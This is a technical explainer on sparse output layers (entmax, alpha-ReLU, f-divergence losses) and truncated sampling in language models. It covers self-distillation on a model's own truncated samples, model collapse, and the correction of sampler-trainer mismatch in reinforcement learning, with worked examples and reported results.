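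Under log loss, label smoothing by design trains the model to match the mixture of human text and uniform noise that Hewitt and colleagues assumed. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target probability of the end token at the first step is about 3 in a million, which is higher than the probability of the 25-token translation calculated above.

The figures below are the percentage of sentences for which the empty string was more probable than the translation that beam search found, averaged over three training runs.

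| Direction | Softmax | Softmax, ε = 0.1 | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Entmax, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 8.1 | 22.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| English to German | 13.0 | 30.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Japanese to English | 23.1 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| English to Japanese | 14.4 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 13.9 |
| Romanian to English | 9.1 | 54.0 | 0.2 | 35.1 |
| English to Romanian | 4.3 | 47.2 | 0.9 | 44.1 |

Entmax almost eliminated the problem, but label smoothing brought much of it back in four of the six translation directions. In three of those four, the result also varied greatly between training runs. Peters and Martins note that Stahlberg and Byrne's main model used settings that imply label smoothing, so label smoothing probably accounts for much of the 51.8%.

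The usual form of label smoothing does not work with entmax, because it adds a KL divergence that becomes infinite when any token has zero probability. Peters and Martins instead put the smoothed target into the entmax loss, which gives

smoothed loss = entmax loss + ε · (logit of the observed token − average logit) + a constant

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the models still gave nonzero probability to only 0.8% to 8.7% of the vocabulary, compared with about 0.1% without smoothing, even though the smoothed target has no zeros. The reason may be that a loss that allows zeros adds only a small penalty for leaving out the target's small probabilities. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible answers, one of which is always right, and ε = 0.1. A model that gives the right answer all the probability gets an infinitely bad log score, but its Brier score is 0.802, only slightly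 below the 0.812 it would get by matching the smoothed target.

Entmax without label smoothing scored 0.6 to 1.1 BLEU points higher than softmax without it. Against softmax with label smoothing, the more usual baseline, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +0.6. Since ordinary beam search already avoids most empty translations, removing them probably explains little of this gain. Peters and Martins compared the beam's output only with the empty string, so their experiment doesn't show whether entmax models still prefer translations that are much too short.

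### The cost of finding the threshold

Softmax can be computed with one sum over the vocabulary, while entmax also requires finding the threshold τ that makes the probabilities sum to one. The value of τ determines which tokens contribute to that sum. Peters and colleagues describe two ways to find τ.

For α = 1.5, the exact method sorts the tokens by logit, then adds them to the kept set one at a time until the threshold fits, as in the earlier four-token example. The kept set is usually small, so the program can sort only the largest logits, for example the top 100.

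Bisection works for any α and needs no sorting. Once the logits have been multiplied by α − 1, the threshold must lie between the largest of them minus 1 and the largest minus N^(1 − α), where N is the size of the vocabulary. At the lower end the top token alone would have a probability of 1, so the sum is at least 1. At the upper end no token has more than 1/N, so the sum is at most 1. The program then repeats three steps:

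1. Try the midpoint of the interval as the threshold and add up the resulting probabilities.
2. If the sum is below 1, the threshold is too high, so keep the lower half of the interval. Otherwise keep the upper half.
3. Stop when the interval is small enough, and divide by the sum to remove the remaining error.

For the earlier example with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 and α = 1.5, the initial interval is 0 to 0.5. The midpoint, 0.25, gives a sum of 0.625, which is less than 1, so the threshold must be lower. After four rounds the interval is 0.063 to 0.094, which contains the exact answer, 0.0886. Each round has to go through the whole vocabulary.

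On one graphics card, the German–English model of Peters and colleagues processed 14,500 words per second in training with softmax, 13,000 with entmax computed by partial sorting, and 10,500 with entmax computed by bisection. Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues (2021), in *Speeding Up Entmax*, found a much larger slowdown for Transformers with vocabularies of up to 60,000 tokens. With full sorting, entmax took up to 2.7 times as long to train as softmax and almost twice as long to translate. Partial sorting reduced the slowdown but did not eliminate it.

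### Alpha-ReLU: a fixed threshold

Tezekbayev and colleagues avoided the search by making τ a constant:

output(x) = max(0, (α − 1) · z(x) − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

This is the entmax formula, except that τ no longer depends on the logits, so the outputs need not sum to one. They call the function alpha-ReLU, after the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They also derived a loss whose gradient, as with softmax and entmax, is the output minus the target, where the target is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the rest. Training therefore pushes the sum of the outputs towards one but does not guarantee it. In two trained models, the outputs summed to about 1.24 and 1.09 on average and stayed close enough to those averages for beam search to compare translations.

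They chose τ by running one batch of text through an untrained network with an entmax output and averaging the thresholds. The values were between 0.14 and 0.33. On the smallest dataset, thresholds from 0 to 10 all gave almost the same final result, though some slowed early training.

They trained every model with α = 1.5 and no label smoothing.

| Translation task | Measure | Softmax | Entmax | Alpha-ReLU |
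|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 172,000 training pairs | BLEU | 35.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| | Empty string preferred | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Training hours | 15.4 | 26.1 | 16.5 |
| English to Russian, 1.3 million pairs | BLEU | 22.4 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| | Empty string preferred | 31.7% | 0% | 0.1% |
| | Training hours | 28.4 | 61.2 | 24.2 |
| English to German, 4.5 million pairs | BLEU | 28.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
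| | Empty string preferred | 29.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| | Training hours | 30.1 | 79.9 | 31.4 |

Alpha-ReLU thus removed nearly all of the extra computation and kept entmax's benefit for empty strings. It also gave zero probability to fewer tokens than entmax, because its threshold was fixed, while the entmax threshold rose during training as the logits grew.

The improvement in quality is less certain. Two annotators rated Russian translations on a 4-point scale without knowing which model had produced them. Softmax and alpha-ReLU averaged 3.3 and entmax 3.2, although softmax had scored well below the others on BLEU. On the largest dataset, the sparse losses did not improve BLEU either. Log loss and the entmax loss have the same ideal model, so the difference between them should shrink as the data grows. Three datasets are too few to confirm this, but experiments on larger language models also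 suggest it.

### Pretraining a model with 1.2 billion parameters

Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, tested sparse losses at a larger scale at Google DeepMind. They start from the optimisation problem that defines softmax and replace the entropy with an f-divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities p are from a set of reference weights q:

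D(p, q) = sum over x of q(x) · f( p(x) / q(x) )

Here f is a convex function that equals zero at 1. Each choice of f gives a function from logits to probabilities and a matching loss. The KL divergence gives softmax and log loss, the chi-square divergence gives sparsemax, and the α-divergence gives entmax. The weights q could make some tokens more likely by default, but learning them from data did not help, so the main experiments gave every token a weight of 1. With these weights, the α = 1.5 loss is the entmax loss that Peters and colleagues had used.

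They pretrained a 1.2-billion-parameter model once with each loss, on 250 billion tokens of web text from C4, and measured how often each version's top prediction was the correct next token.

| Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 48.66% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 48.70% |
| Sparsemax | 46.75% |

The difference of 0.04 points is a tie, although Roulet and colleagues describe entmax as slightly better. The result still shows that a model can learn from scratch with this loss, at this scale, without losing accuracy. But accuracy depends only on the top token, so it doesn't measure the tail of the distribution, and Roulet and colleagues did not evaluate any text that the pretrained models generated.

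### Fine-tuning and distillation

Roulet and colleagues evaluated generated text in a second set of experiments. They fine-tuned T5-base, a 250-million-parameter model that Google had pretrained with log loss, to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They also tried distillation, training the small model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger, 800-million-parameter model. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in word pairs with reference summaries.

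Entmax with α = 1.5 and sparsemax both scored higher than log loss, in fine-tuning and in distillation. The paper shows these scores in a bar chart but doesn't give the numbers. Each model generated text by sampling at temperature 1, using the function that matched its training loss. The log-loss model therefore used softmax, which gives every token some probability, while the other two could give unlikely tokens zero probability. Truncating the softmax or lowering its temperature would have made the comparison fairer.

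To test whether the zeros themselves had helped, Roulet and colleagues also generated summaries from all the fine-tuned models with ordinary softmax. They got nearly identical scores, and conclude that the benefit comes from the training loss and that people can use these losses without changing the software that generates text.

This seems to contradict the GPT-2 experiment, where sampling with a function that did not match the loss gave much worse results. The two studies used different measures, and ε-perplexity is more sensitive than ROUGE-2 to how probability is spread over the tail. The starting model probably matters too. The entmax loss can leave logits too close together for softmax, but T5's pretraining with log loss had presumably spread them far enough apart. The advice to keep using softmax may therefore fail for a model pretrained with the entmax loss.

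Shao and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, but also only in fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B to follow instructions on 52,000 examples, replacing log loss with the Brier score and another strictly proper scoring rule. They report that the improvements they had seen in smaller models carried over. The models kept their softmax, so changing the loss again appeared to help without giving any token zero probability.

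### Why large models still use softmax

Softmax still appears to be the standard output layer of large released models. Roulet and colleagues call log loss the loss of choice for next-token prediction and describe people fine-tuning open models that were pretrained with it. Ji and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on decoding as optimisation, call softmax sampling the standard choice for generating text and propose sparsemax only as a decoding rule. Neither paper names a released model with a sparse output layer. This evidence is indirect, and a model whose design is kept secret could be an exception. Other recent work on entmax, such as *AdaSplash-2* (2026) and *EntmaxKV* (2026), uses it in attention rather than in the output layer.

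Part of the explanation is historical. Shao and colleagues point out that every strictly proper scoring rule except log loss needs the whole distribution, which is impossible to compute over all texts. The entmax loss avoids this problem by applying the rule to one token at a time, but by then log loss had become the default.

Speed is a weaker explanation than it was in 2019. Roulet and colleagues found that bisection added almost nothing to the running time of an image classifier, although a classifier has far fewer outputs than a language model. In a large language model, computing each logit already takes thousands of multiplications, so a few dozen more operations per logit should add little arithmetic. Repeatedly reading the logits from memory could still slow the program down.

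The lack of a demonstrated benefit is probably more important. The largest published comparison in pretraining ended in a tie, and Shao and colleagues said they only fine-tuned because pretraining is so expensive. A developer who switched could also no longer compare models by ordinary perplexity, and would have to replace any training penalty that uses a KL divergence from a model that assigns zero probabilities.

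Truncation during generation requires almost no extra computation and lets the user choose how many tokens to exclude, such as more for a calculation and fewer for a story. A decoder can also avoid producing an empty string by forbidding the end-of-sequence token at the first step.

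## Fine-tuning a model on its own truncated samples

Entmax builds zeros into the output layer. A simpler way to train truncation into a model is to keep the softmax and the log loss, and fine-tune the model on text it generated with truncation. The tokens that truncation removed never appear as targets, so training pushes their probabilities towards zero. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this at Apple in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They didn't check whether any of the programs in the training data worked, and still reported large gains in programming.

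### The procedure and its results

Simple self-distillation, as they call it, has four steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 programming-contest problems, without solutions.
2. Have the model write one solution to each, with a chosen temperature, k and p. Discard only empty answers and one-line stubs.
3. Fine-tune the same model on these solutions with ordinary log loss.
4. Generate from the fine-tuned model with a second choice of temperature, k and p.

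They applied this to six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The "thinking" models and GPT-OSS-20B write out long reasoning before they answer, while the "instruct" models do not. They tested the models on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, dated February to May 2025, with ten attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

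| Model | Temperature, k and p for the training samples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8, 20, 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1, 20, 0.95 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
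| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2, 20, 0.95 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2, no truncation | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained most on hard problems, where its pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Its overall gain of 12.9 points amounts to about 17 of the 131 problems, and the thinking version's 2.1-point gain to fewer than three.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for good temperatures on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have inflated the headline figure. On an older set of 374 problems, the two Qwen instruct models still gained 8.5 and 11.4 points, but Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 each, and the pass@5 of GPT-OSS-20B fell by 1.3. The method clearly helped the two Qwen instruct models, but the evidence that it helped the other four models is weaker.

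For two of those four, some of the gain may come from different decoding settings rather than training. The original GPT-OSS-20B generated its answers without truncation, while the fine-tuned version used k = 20 and p = 0.95. The Llama comparison went from temperature 0.9 without top-k to temperature 0.7 with k = 20.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *SPECTRUM* that pass@k does not measure how varied a model's solutions to a problem are. If a model solves a problem with probability a, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − a)^k, whether its correct programs are all different or all the same. Zhang and colleagues take the large gains in pass@5 as a sign that the models kept their variety, but the gains show only that there are now more problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct has a reasonable chance of solving.

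The effects outside contest programming depended on model size. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores in mathematics, general programming, code understanding and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the AIME because it often answered with a block of code and no final number. However, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained about ten points at predicting the outputs of short programs.

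### Why one temperature does not suit every position

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by a conflict between two kinds of positions in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the value after "if n ==". At a fork, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions. For example, the model could begin a function with a loop or a recursive call.

Suppose a program has 100 locks and one fork. At each lock, the model gives the right token 99% probability and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100 wrong tokens. At the fork, it gives 70% to a popular approach that fails on this problem and 30% to one that works. The last column shows how often the program would be correct if training had removed the wrong tokens at the locks.

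| Temperature | All 100 locks right | Working approach at the fork | Correct program | Correct program, no tail at the locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 36.6% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| 1.5 | almost 0% | 36.2% | almost 0% | 36.2% |

Lowering the temperature reduces errors at the locks but makes the model choose the popular approach at the fork even more often, and raising it has the opposite effects. Once the locks have no tail, temperature doesn't affect them, so a user can raise it to make the other approach more likely.

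This helps only if the model's most likely approach is wrong. If that approach were right, the lowest temperature would be best both before and after training. This explanation fits the larger gains on hard problems, where the most likely approach is presumably wrong more often.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar toy model with 16 tokens, one fork and three locks. Self-distillation raised its best success rate from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the best temperature rose from 0.64 to 2.09. They also compared Qwen3-30B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning, and found that the fine-tuned model had less probability in its tail. But when they raised the temperature under the same truncation rule, the fine-tuned model kept more tokens than the original and spread its probability more evenly over them. The original kept little more than one token, so a higher temperature could add little variety to its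 output. Part of the benefit may therefore come from undoing the excessive sharpness that post-training often causes.

### How the loss trains the truncation in

The loss for one context shows how truncated samples affect the tail. To generate the training text, the original model samples the next token from q, its distribution after temperature, truncation and rescaling. Let S be the set of tokens that truncation keeps. The model in training has the distribution p, and its kept mass K is the total probability that p gives to the tokens in S.

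1. Every training token comes from S, because q is zero elsewhere.
2. For a token x in S, p(x) equals K times the share of K that belongs to x. Write p_S(x) for this share.
3. The log loss −ln p(x) is therefore −ln K − ln p_S(x).
4. Averaging over q gives

loss = −ln K + (average of −ln p_S(x) over x drawn from q)

The first term trains the model to reproduce the truncation. It is zero only when the model gives all its probability to the kept set S, so training lowers it by moving probability out of the tail. The second term depends only on the relative probabilities within S.

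In the four-token example from nucleus sampling, with temperature 1 and p = 0.8, the decoder keeps a and b, which have a combined probability of 0.881. The first term starts at 0.127 and the second at 0.582. As before, the gradient for each logit is the model's probability minus the target, so a positive value pushes the logit down.

| Token | Original probability | Target q | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
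| a | 0.644 | 0.731 | −0.087 |
| b | 0.237 | 0.269 | −0.032 |
| c | 0.087 | 0 | +0.087 |
| d | 0.032 | 0 | +0.032 |

In human text, c and d would sometimes be the observed token, which would raise their logits. They never occur in this context in truncated samples, so every update lowers their logits. Because the model still uses a softmax, its tail probabilities get smaller but never reach zero.

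Without truncation and at temperature 1, the target q would be the model's own distribution and the average gradient would be zero. Self-distillation works only because the sampling settings make the distribution of the training text differ from the model's own.

Temperature is the other source of that difference. For a training temperature T other than 1, Zhang and colleagues split the second term further:

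loss = −ln K + (1 − T) · H(p_S) + T · KL(q‖p_S at temperature T) + a constant

Here H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, which, like ordinary entropy, is higher for a flatter distribution. At the start of training the KL divergence is zero, because the model in training is still the one that produced q. With T = 1.6 the entropy has a coefficient of −0.6, so training first flattens the distribution within the kept set. The KL term then stops it from becoming flatter than q.

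The same loss therefore acts differently at locks and forks. If S contains a single token, there is nothing to flatten, so only the −ln K term has any effect. If S contains several, training removes the tail and also makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens more equal.

### Could a decoder do the same without training?

To test whether better decoding settings alone could match fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original models. The pass@1 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct varied only between 41.3% and 43.5%. The fine-tuned version beat the best of these by 11.8 points, and the margins for the other Qwen models were 5.8 points for 4B-Instruct, 2.2 for 4B-Thinking and 1.1 for 30B-Thinking.

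They also give a mathematical reason. Applying temperature, top-k and nucleus truncation once each, in any order, always amounts to keeping some number of the most likely tokens and raising their probabilities to a common power. The decoder therefore cannot change the ranking of those tokens, or flatten the distribution at forks while sharpening it at locks.

However, the decoder in the 100-lock example could succeed without training by truncating first, with p = 0.95, and then applying a temperature of 1.5. This keeps one token at each lock and both at the fork, so the program is correct 36.2% of the time. Common software applies the temperature first, and a high temperature enlarges the set of tokens that truncation keeps. Zhang and colleagues reply that truncating first still relies on the original model's probabilities, which may be too high in the tail at a lock or too low to keep a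 useful token at a fork. But their training samples come from the same probabilities, so they have the same weakness.

If fine-tuning fitted its target perfectly, a decoder could reproduce the fine-tuned model's sampling distribution exactly by applying the training settings to the original model's distribution and then applying the evaluation settings to the result. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, this means temperature 1.6 with k = 20 and p = 0.8, followed by temperature 0.9 with the same k and p. The two temperatures multiply to 1.44. The two truncations are equivalent to a single nucleus whose p varies by context between 0.64 and 0.8.

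A perfectly fitted model would therefore behave much like the original model at temperature 1.44 with slightly stricter truncation. The temperature sweep on the original model, which used k = 20 and p = 0.8, should have come close to this if it included high enough temperatures, yet it never exceeded 43.5%. So the extra 11.8 points probably come from differences between the trained network and its target. The network was trained on only one sampled token in each context and had to generalise from similar contexts, which may have averaged out some of the original model's errors. Running the two-stage decoder on the original model would test this directly, but the published sweep does not include that run.

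### Training on gibberish

Zhang and colleagues also tried training data that was almost useless as code, sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and even outputs that began sensibly often turned into a mixture of languages partway through. The training loss ended at 11.29, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 80,000.

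The fine-tuned model nevertheless reached a pass@1 of 48.1% and a pass@5 of 64.0%, up from 42.4% and 53.5%. These are the best results from 100 combinations of training length and evaluation temperature, selected on the test problems, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original pass@1, and the good ones had neighboring settings, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

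This rules out the idea that the model improved mainly by imitating correct programs. It also counts against truncation as the full explanation. The training data had no truncation, so the kept set was the whole vocabulary and the −ln K term was zero throughout. The gain of 5.7 points therefore did not come from learning to truncate.

The formula for a perfectly fitted model does not explain the gain either. With untruncated data, training only multiplies the sampling temperature by the training temperature, so the fine-tuned model at temperature 0.9 should match the original at temperature 1.8 under the same truncation. The original model would be unlikely to score 48.1% at that setting, since it scored at most 43.5% at lower temperatures.

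Truncation in the training data did seem to help. In a separate search with shorter training, the best run used samples drawn at temperature 2 with k = 10 and reached 49.7%, more than any untruncated run in that search. This is only about two problems more than the model that scored 48.1%, although that model had trained for longer. The headline result of 55.3% also used truncated data, but its temperature and evaluation settings were different too, so its lead over the 48.1% model does not isolate the effect of truncation.

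The model trained on gibberish still needed truncation when it generated its answers, because training at temperature 2 had made it put more probability in the tail. All 100 combinations used k = 20 and p = 0.95 to cut off the tail, but performance still fell below the original model's at an evaluation temperature of 1.3.

All six models in the main results also used truncation after fine-tuning, with k = 20 and p of 0.8 or 0.95. The experiments therefore show that self-distillation can improve truncated decoding. Showing that a model trained on truncated samples can do without truncation would require a test with plain sampling.

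### Two less favourable results

Long and colleagues tried similar sampling settings on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, they sampled 16 solutions to each of 291 simple Python problems at temperature 1.5 with k = 20 and p = 0.8, then trained the model on all of them. Its pass@1 on 500 other problems was 37.8% before training, 37.8% after the first round and 36.0% after the fifth.

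This is weak evidence against the Apple results. Long and colleagues say their experiment does not reproduce the original at its larger scale. They trained only a small set of added weights, ran the experiment once, and tested every model at temperature 0.8, which may be too high for a model trained on flattened samples. Still, the experiment shows that this kind of fine-tuning does not always improve a model.

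Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions to about 9,000 programming questions, and it became worse than the original model on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. When they instead had the model check its solutions with a series of prompts and trained it only on those that passed every check, its score rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on v5 and from 37.5% to 41.9% on v6.

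Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8 with p = 0.95, so their training data was sharper than the model's own distribution, whereas the Apple group used flatter data for every model except Llama. The two results are therefore compatible, because self-distillation may need a filter only when the sampling settings are not right. No published study has yet compared the two kinds of settings on the same model with and without filtering.

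### Truncated targets from a teacher

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from a separate teacher model. Storing the teacher's full distribution at every position of a large training set takes a lot of space, so an obvious shortcut is to store only the k largest probabilities. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that these sparse targets are biased and give the student no information about the tail.

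Self-distillation makes use of this same bias. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 and the developer stores only the top two, the student is trained to give those two 0.731 and 0.269 and the others zero, so it becomes more confident than its teacher.

Leaving the stored probabilities unscaled does not help. The targets then add up to 0.881, and the gradient for each logit is 0.881 times the student's probability, minus the stored probability. For token a, this is zero when the student's probability is 0.644 / 0.881, which is again 0.731.

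The proposed remedy is importance sampling. Instead of always storing the top tokens, the program draws tokens at random and weights them so that the average target equals the teacher's full distribution. The simplest version draws ten tokens from the teacher's distribution and gives each a weight of 0.1. Token d usually gets a target of zero and occasionally 0.1 or more, with an average of 0.032. Individual targets are noisy, but the student learns the right probabilities over many positions.

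*Sparse Logit Sampling* reports that its method matched distillation from the full distribution while storing 0.01% of the teacher's logits, or about 13 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. The tests used models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

Truncated targets are therefore a flaw when a developer distils a general-purpose model, because the student should learn the teacher's knowledge of rare words, much of which is in the tail. In contest programming, a rare token is more likely to be a mistake, and removing the tail is the purpose of the method. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama got worse in other domains, which is a reason for caution even there, although training only on contest problems could have caused this without any truncation.

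### What happens over several rounds

The risk to rare content grows if a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Even plain sampling loses some of it by chance. For example, an expression with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in the 10,000 samples used to train the next model. Truncation always removes tokens outside the kept set, and later rounds have no data from which to recover them.

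Repeated nucleus sampling also keeps removing tokens, because each round applies p to the distribution left by the previous one. Suppose that 500 nouns are equally likely in some context and that the model fits its samples perfectly in every round. With p = 0.95, the first round keeps 475 nouns, the second 452 and the fifth 389. The process stops only when every remaining token has a probability above 5%, so at most 19 tokens can remain in any context, however many were suitable at first. With p = 0.8, the limit is four. Top-k sampling, by contrast, cuts the set to k tokens in the first round and removes no more after that.

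A real network does not fit its samples perfectly and can give some probability back to tokens that truncation removed, because those tokens appeared in similar contexts during training. Long and colleagues measured how much variety survives by counting the structurally different correct programs a model produced in 64 attempts at each problem. In the main version of their experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated its training data at temperature 0.8 with p = 0.95.

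| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.9% | 41.5% |
| Pass@64 | 72.0% | 70.4% |
| Different correct programs per problem | 12.8 | 8.5 |

Single attempts became more reliable, but the number of different solutions fell by a third. This loss of variety carried over to a separate set of introductory programming problems, where the share the model could solve within 16 attempts fell from 41.5% to 35.5%.

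The temperature of 0.8 also contributed to the loss of variety. If the model fitted its samples perfectly each round, five rounds at this temperature would sharpen the distribution as much as sampling once at temperature 0.33. The Apple-style settings use a high temperature, which works against this sharpening, and with them the model kept more of its variety but lost accuracy. Over five rounds, the number of different correct programs in 16 attempts fell from 4.0 to only 3.7 with these settings, but to 3.1 at temperature 0.8. Flattening the distribution over the kept tokens seems to offset part of the damage from truncation, at least over a few rounds.

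The same process can affect models even if their developers never intended to use self-training, because web text increasingly includes the output of earlier models. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses it using scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and parameters. In its theory, synthetic data can weaken or end this improvement and make a model lose skills it would otherwise have had. The paper supports this theory with experiments on an arithmetic task and on text generated by Llama 2.

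Long and colleagues cite two more studies from 2024. Ilia Shumailov and others studied how models degrade when they train on generated data, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and others described a way to limit the damage by adding synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it. Human text then continues to supply the rare words that truncated samples leave out. But training on human text also raises the probabilities of tail tokens again, so a developer who mixes in enough of it to protect rare content will undo part of the truncation that the samples were meant to teach.

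## Truncated distributions in reinforcement learning

Simple self-distillation trains a model on its own truncated samples whether or not they are correct. Reinforcement learning also uses text the model generates, but it scores each answer and makes the good ones more likely. Some developers truncate during sampling to keep nonsense tokens out of the training data. Training then adjusts the full distribution, although the answers came from the truncated one. Without a correction, this mismatch can ruin a model in a few dozen steps.

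### Scoring answers and correcting for the sampler

For each problem, the program generates a group of answers, called rollouts, and gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The trainer changes the log-probability of every token in the answer in proportion to the advantage, so better answers become more likely and worse ones less likely.

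The sampling distribution often differs slightly from the one in training. A separate program built for speed usually generates the answers, and the trainer may have updated the model since. To correct for this, the trainer multiplies each token's update by

ratio = probability under the current model / probability with which the sampler drew the token

If the sampler was twice as likely as the current model to draw a token, the ratio is 0.5, which halves that token's influence. This is a form of importance sampling, and it works only if the sampler can draw every token that the current model might produce.

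### How truncation distorts the update

Suppose the model gives tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and top-p sampling with p = 0.8 cuts c. The sampler then draws b with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.333. The trainer doesn't apply the truncation, so it computes 0.3. The ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 0.9, although the model has not changed. If the trainer also removes c before computing its probabilities, it gets 0.333 and the ratio is 1.

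The harm is easiest to see when every answer has the same advantage. There is then nothing to learn, and the updates should cancel out on average. The average push on a token's logit is the sampling probability minus the trainer's probability, multiplied by the ratio if the trainer uses one. For an advantage of 1:

| Token | Model's probability | Sampling probability | Push, no correction | Push with the ratio | Push with the same mask |
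|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.667 | +0.067 | +0.060 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.333 | +0.033 | +0.030 | 0 |
| c | 0.1 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.090 | 0 |

The ratio shrinks the unwanted push by only a tenth. It cannot shrink the push further because the sampler never draws c, so there is no sample of c to give more weight.

Some software hides the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) note in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that vLLM by default reports probabilities from before truncation. The trainer then computes an importance ratio of exactly 1, even though the mismatch still has its full effect on training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the sampler report probabilities from the distribution it actually drew from.

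*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this unwanted push "drift". When the advantage is positive, drift pulls the model towards the truncated distribution, as self-distillation does. When the advantage is negative, drift pushes the model away from that distribution and makes the tail larger.

The drift doesn't cancel, even though advantages within a group sum to zero. Many trainers give every token equal weight, so long answers count for more, and wrong answers tend to be longer. If a correct answer of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one of 2,000 tokens has −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.17. Marek and Ryabinin add that the expected advantage varies within answers. It is positive after a promising beginning and negative after a mistake, so the model drifts in different directions in different contexts.

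### Sampling masks at DeepSeek and Microsoft

In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) explains that truncated sampling stops extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, but that the resulting difference in available tokens between the sampler and the trainer violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilises training. Its fix, called Keep Sampling Mask, records which tokens survived truncation at each position. The trainer then sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity before applying softmax, so both distributions cover the same tokens.

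The report's only evidence is a statement that top-p sampling with the mask kept the model's language consistent. The report gives no figures and no comparison with an unmasked run. DeepSeek also rewarded language consistency directly, so the mask's effect is hard to isolate.

Microsoft AI (2026) used the same mask for its MAI-Thinking-1 model and reported that training without it could diverge within a few steps. It also found top-p sampling about as effective as a language reward at preventing isolated foreign words. Like DeepSeek, it published no figures for these comparisons, but the fact that two developers used the mask in large training runs is some evidence that it is useful.

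Microsoft's trainer accepts answers from versions of the model up to 40 updates old. The current model might keep a different set of tokens than the older version did, but the trainer uses the recorded set, so the ratio reflects only how the model's probabilities within that set have changed.

### What happens without a mask

Wang and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the two company reports lack. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems, sampling with k = 20 and p = 0.95. In some runs the trainer counted answers cut off at the length limit as failures, which made the average advantage per token negative. In others it left them out of the update, which made the average positive. To correct for truncated sampling, the trainer computed the kept set from its own logits and rescaled the probabilities within it, which has nearly the same effect as using a recorded mask.

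The entropy of the model's full next-token distribution started at 0.30 nats, and its accuracy on held-out problems at about 45%. These are the results after 100 steps, or 50 for the first row:

| Sampling and training | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, uncorrected, cut-off answers count as failures | 4.4 to 5.5 | 0% |
| Truncated, uncorrected, cut-off answers left out | 0.07 | 65% |
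| Truncated, trainer rescales over the kept set | 0.21 to 0.26 | 69% |
| No truncation, advantages adjusted for length | 0.22 to 0.26 | 70% |

These results match the paper's theorem, the sign law. If a sampler favours likely tokens more than the model does, as every common truncation rule does, then a constant positive advantage lowers entropy and a constant negative one raises it. The theorem covers the average effect of a small update at a single position. The experiment shows that entropy can also move in the predicted direction in a real network, where all positions share the same weights.

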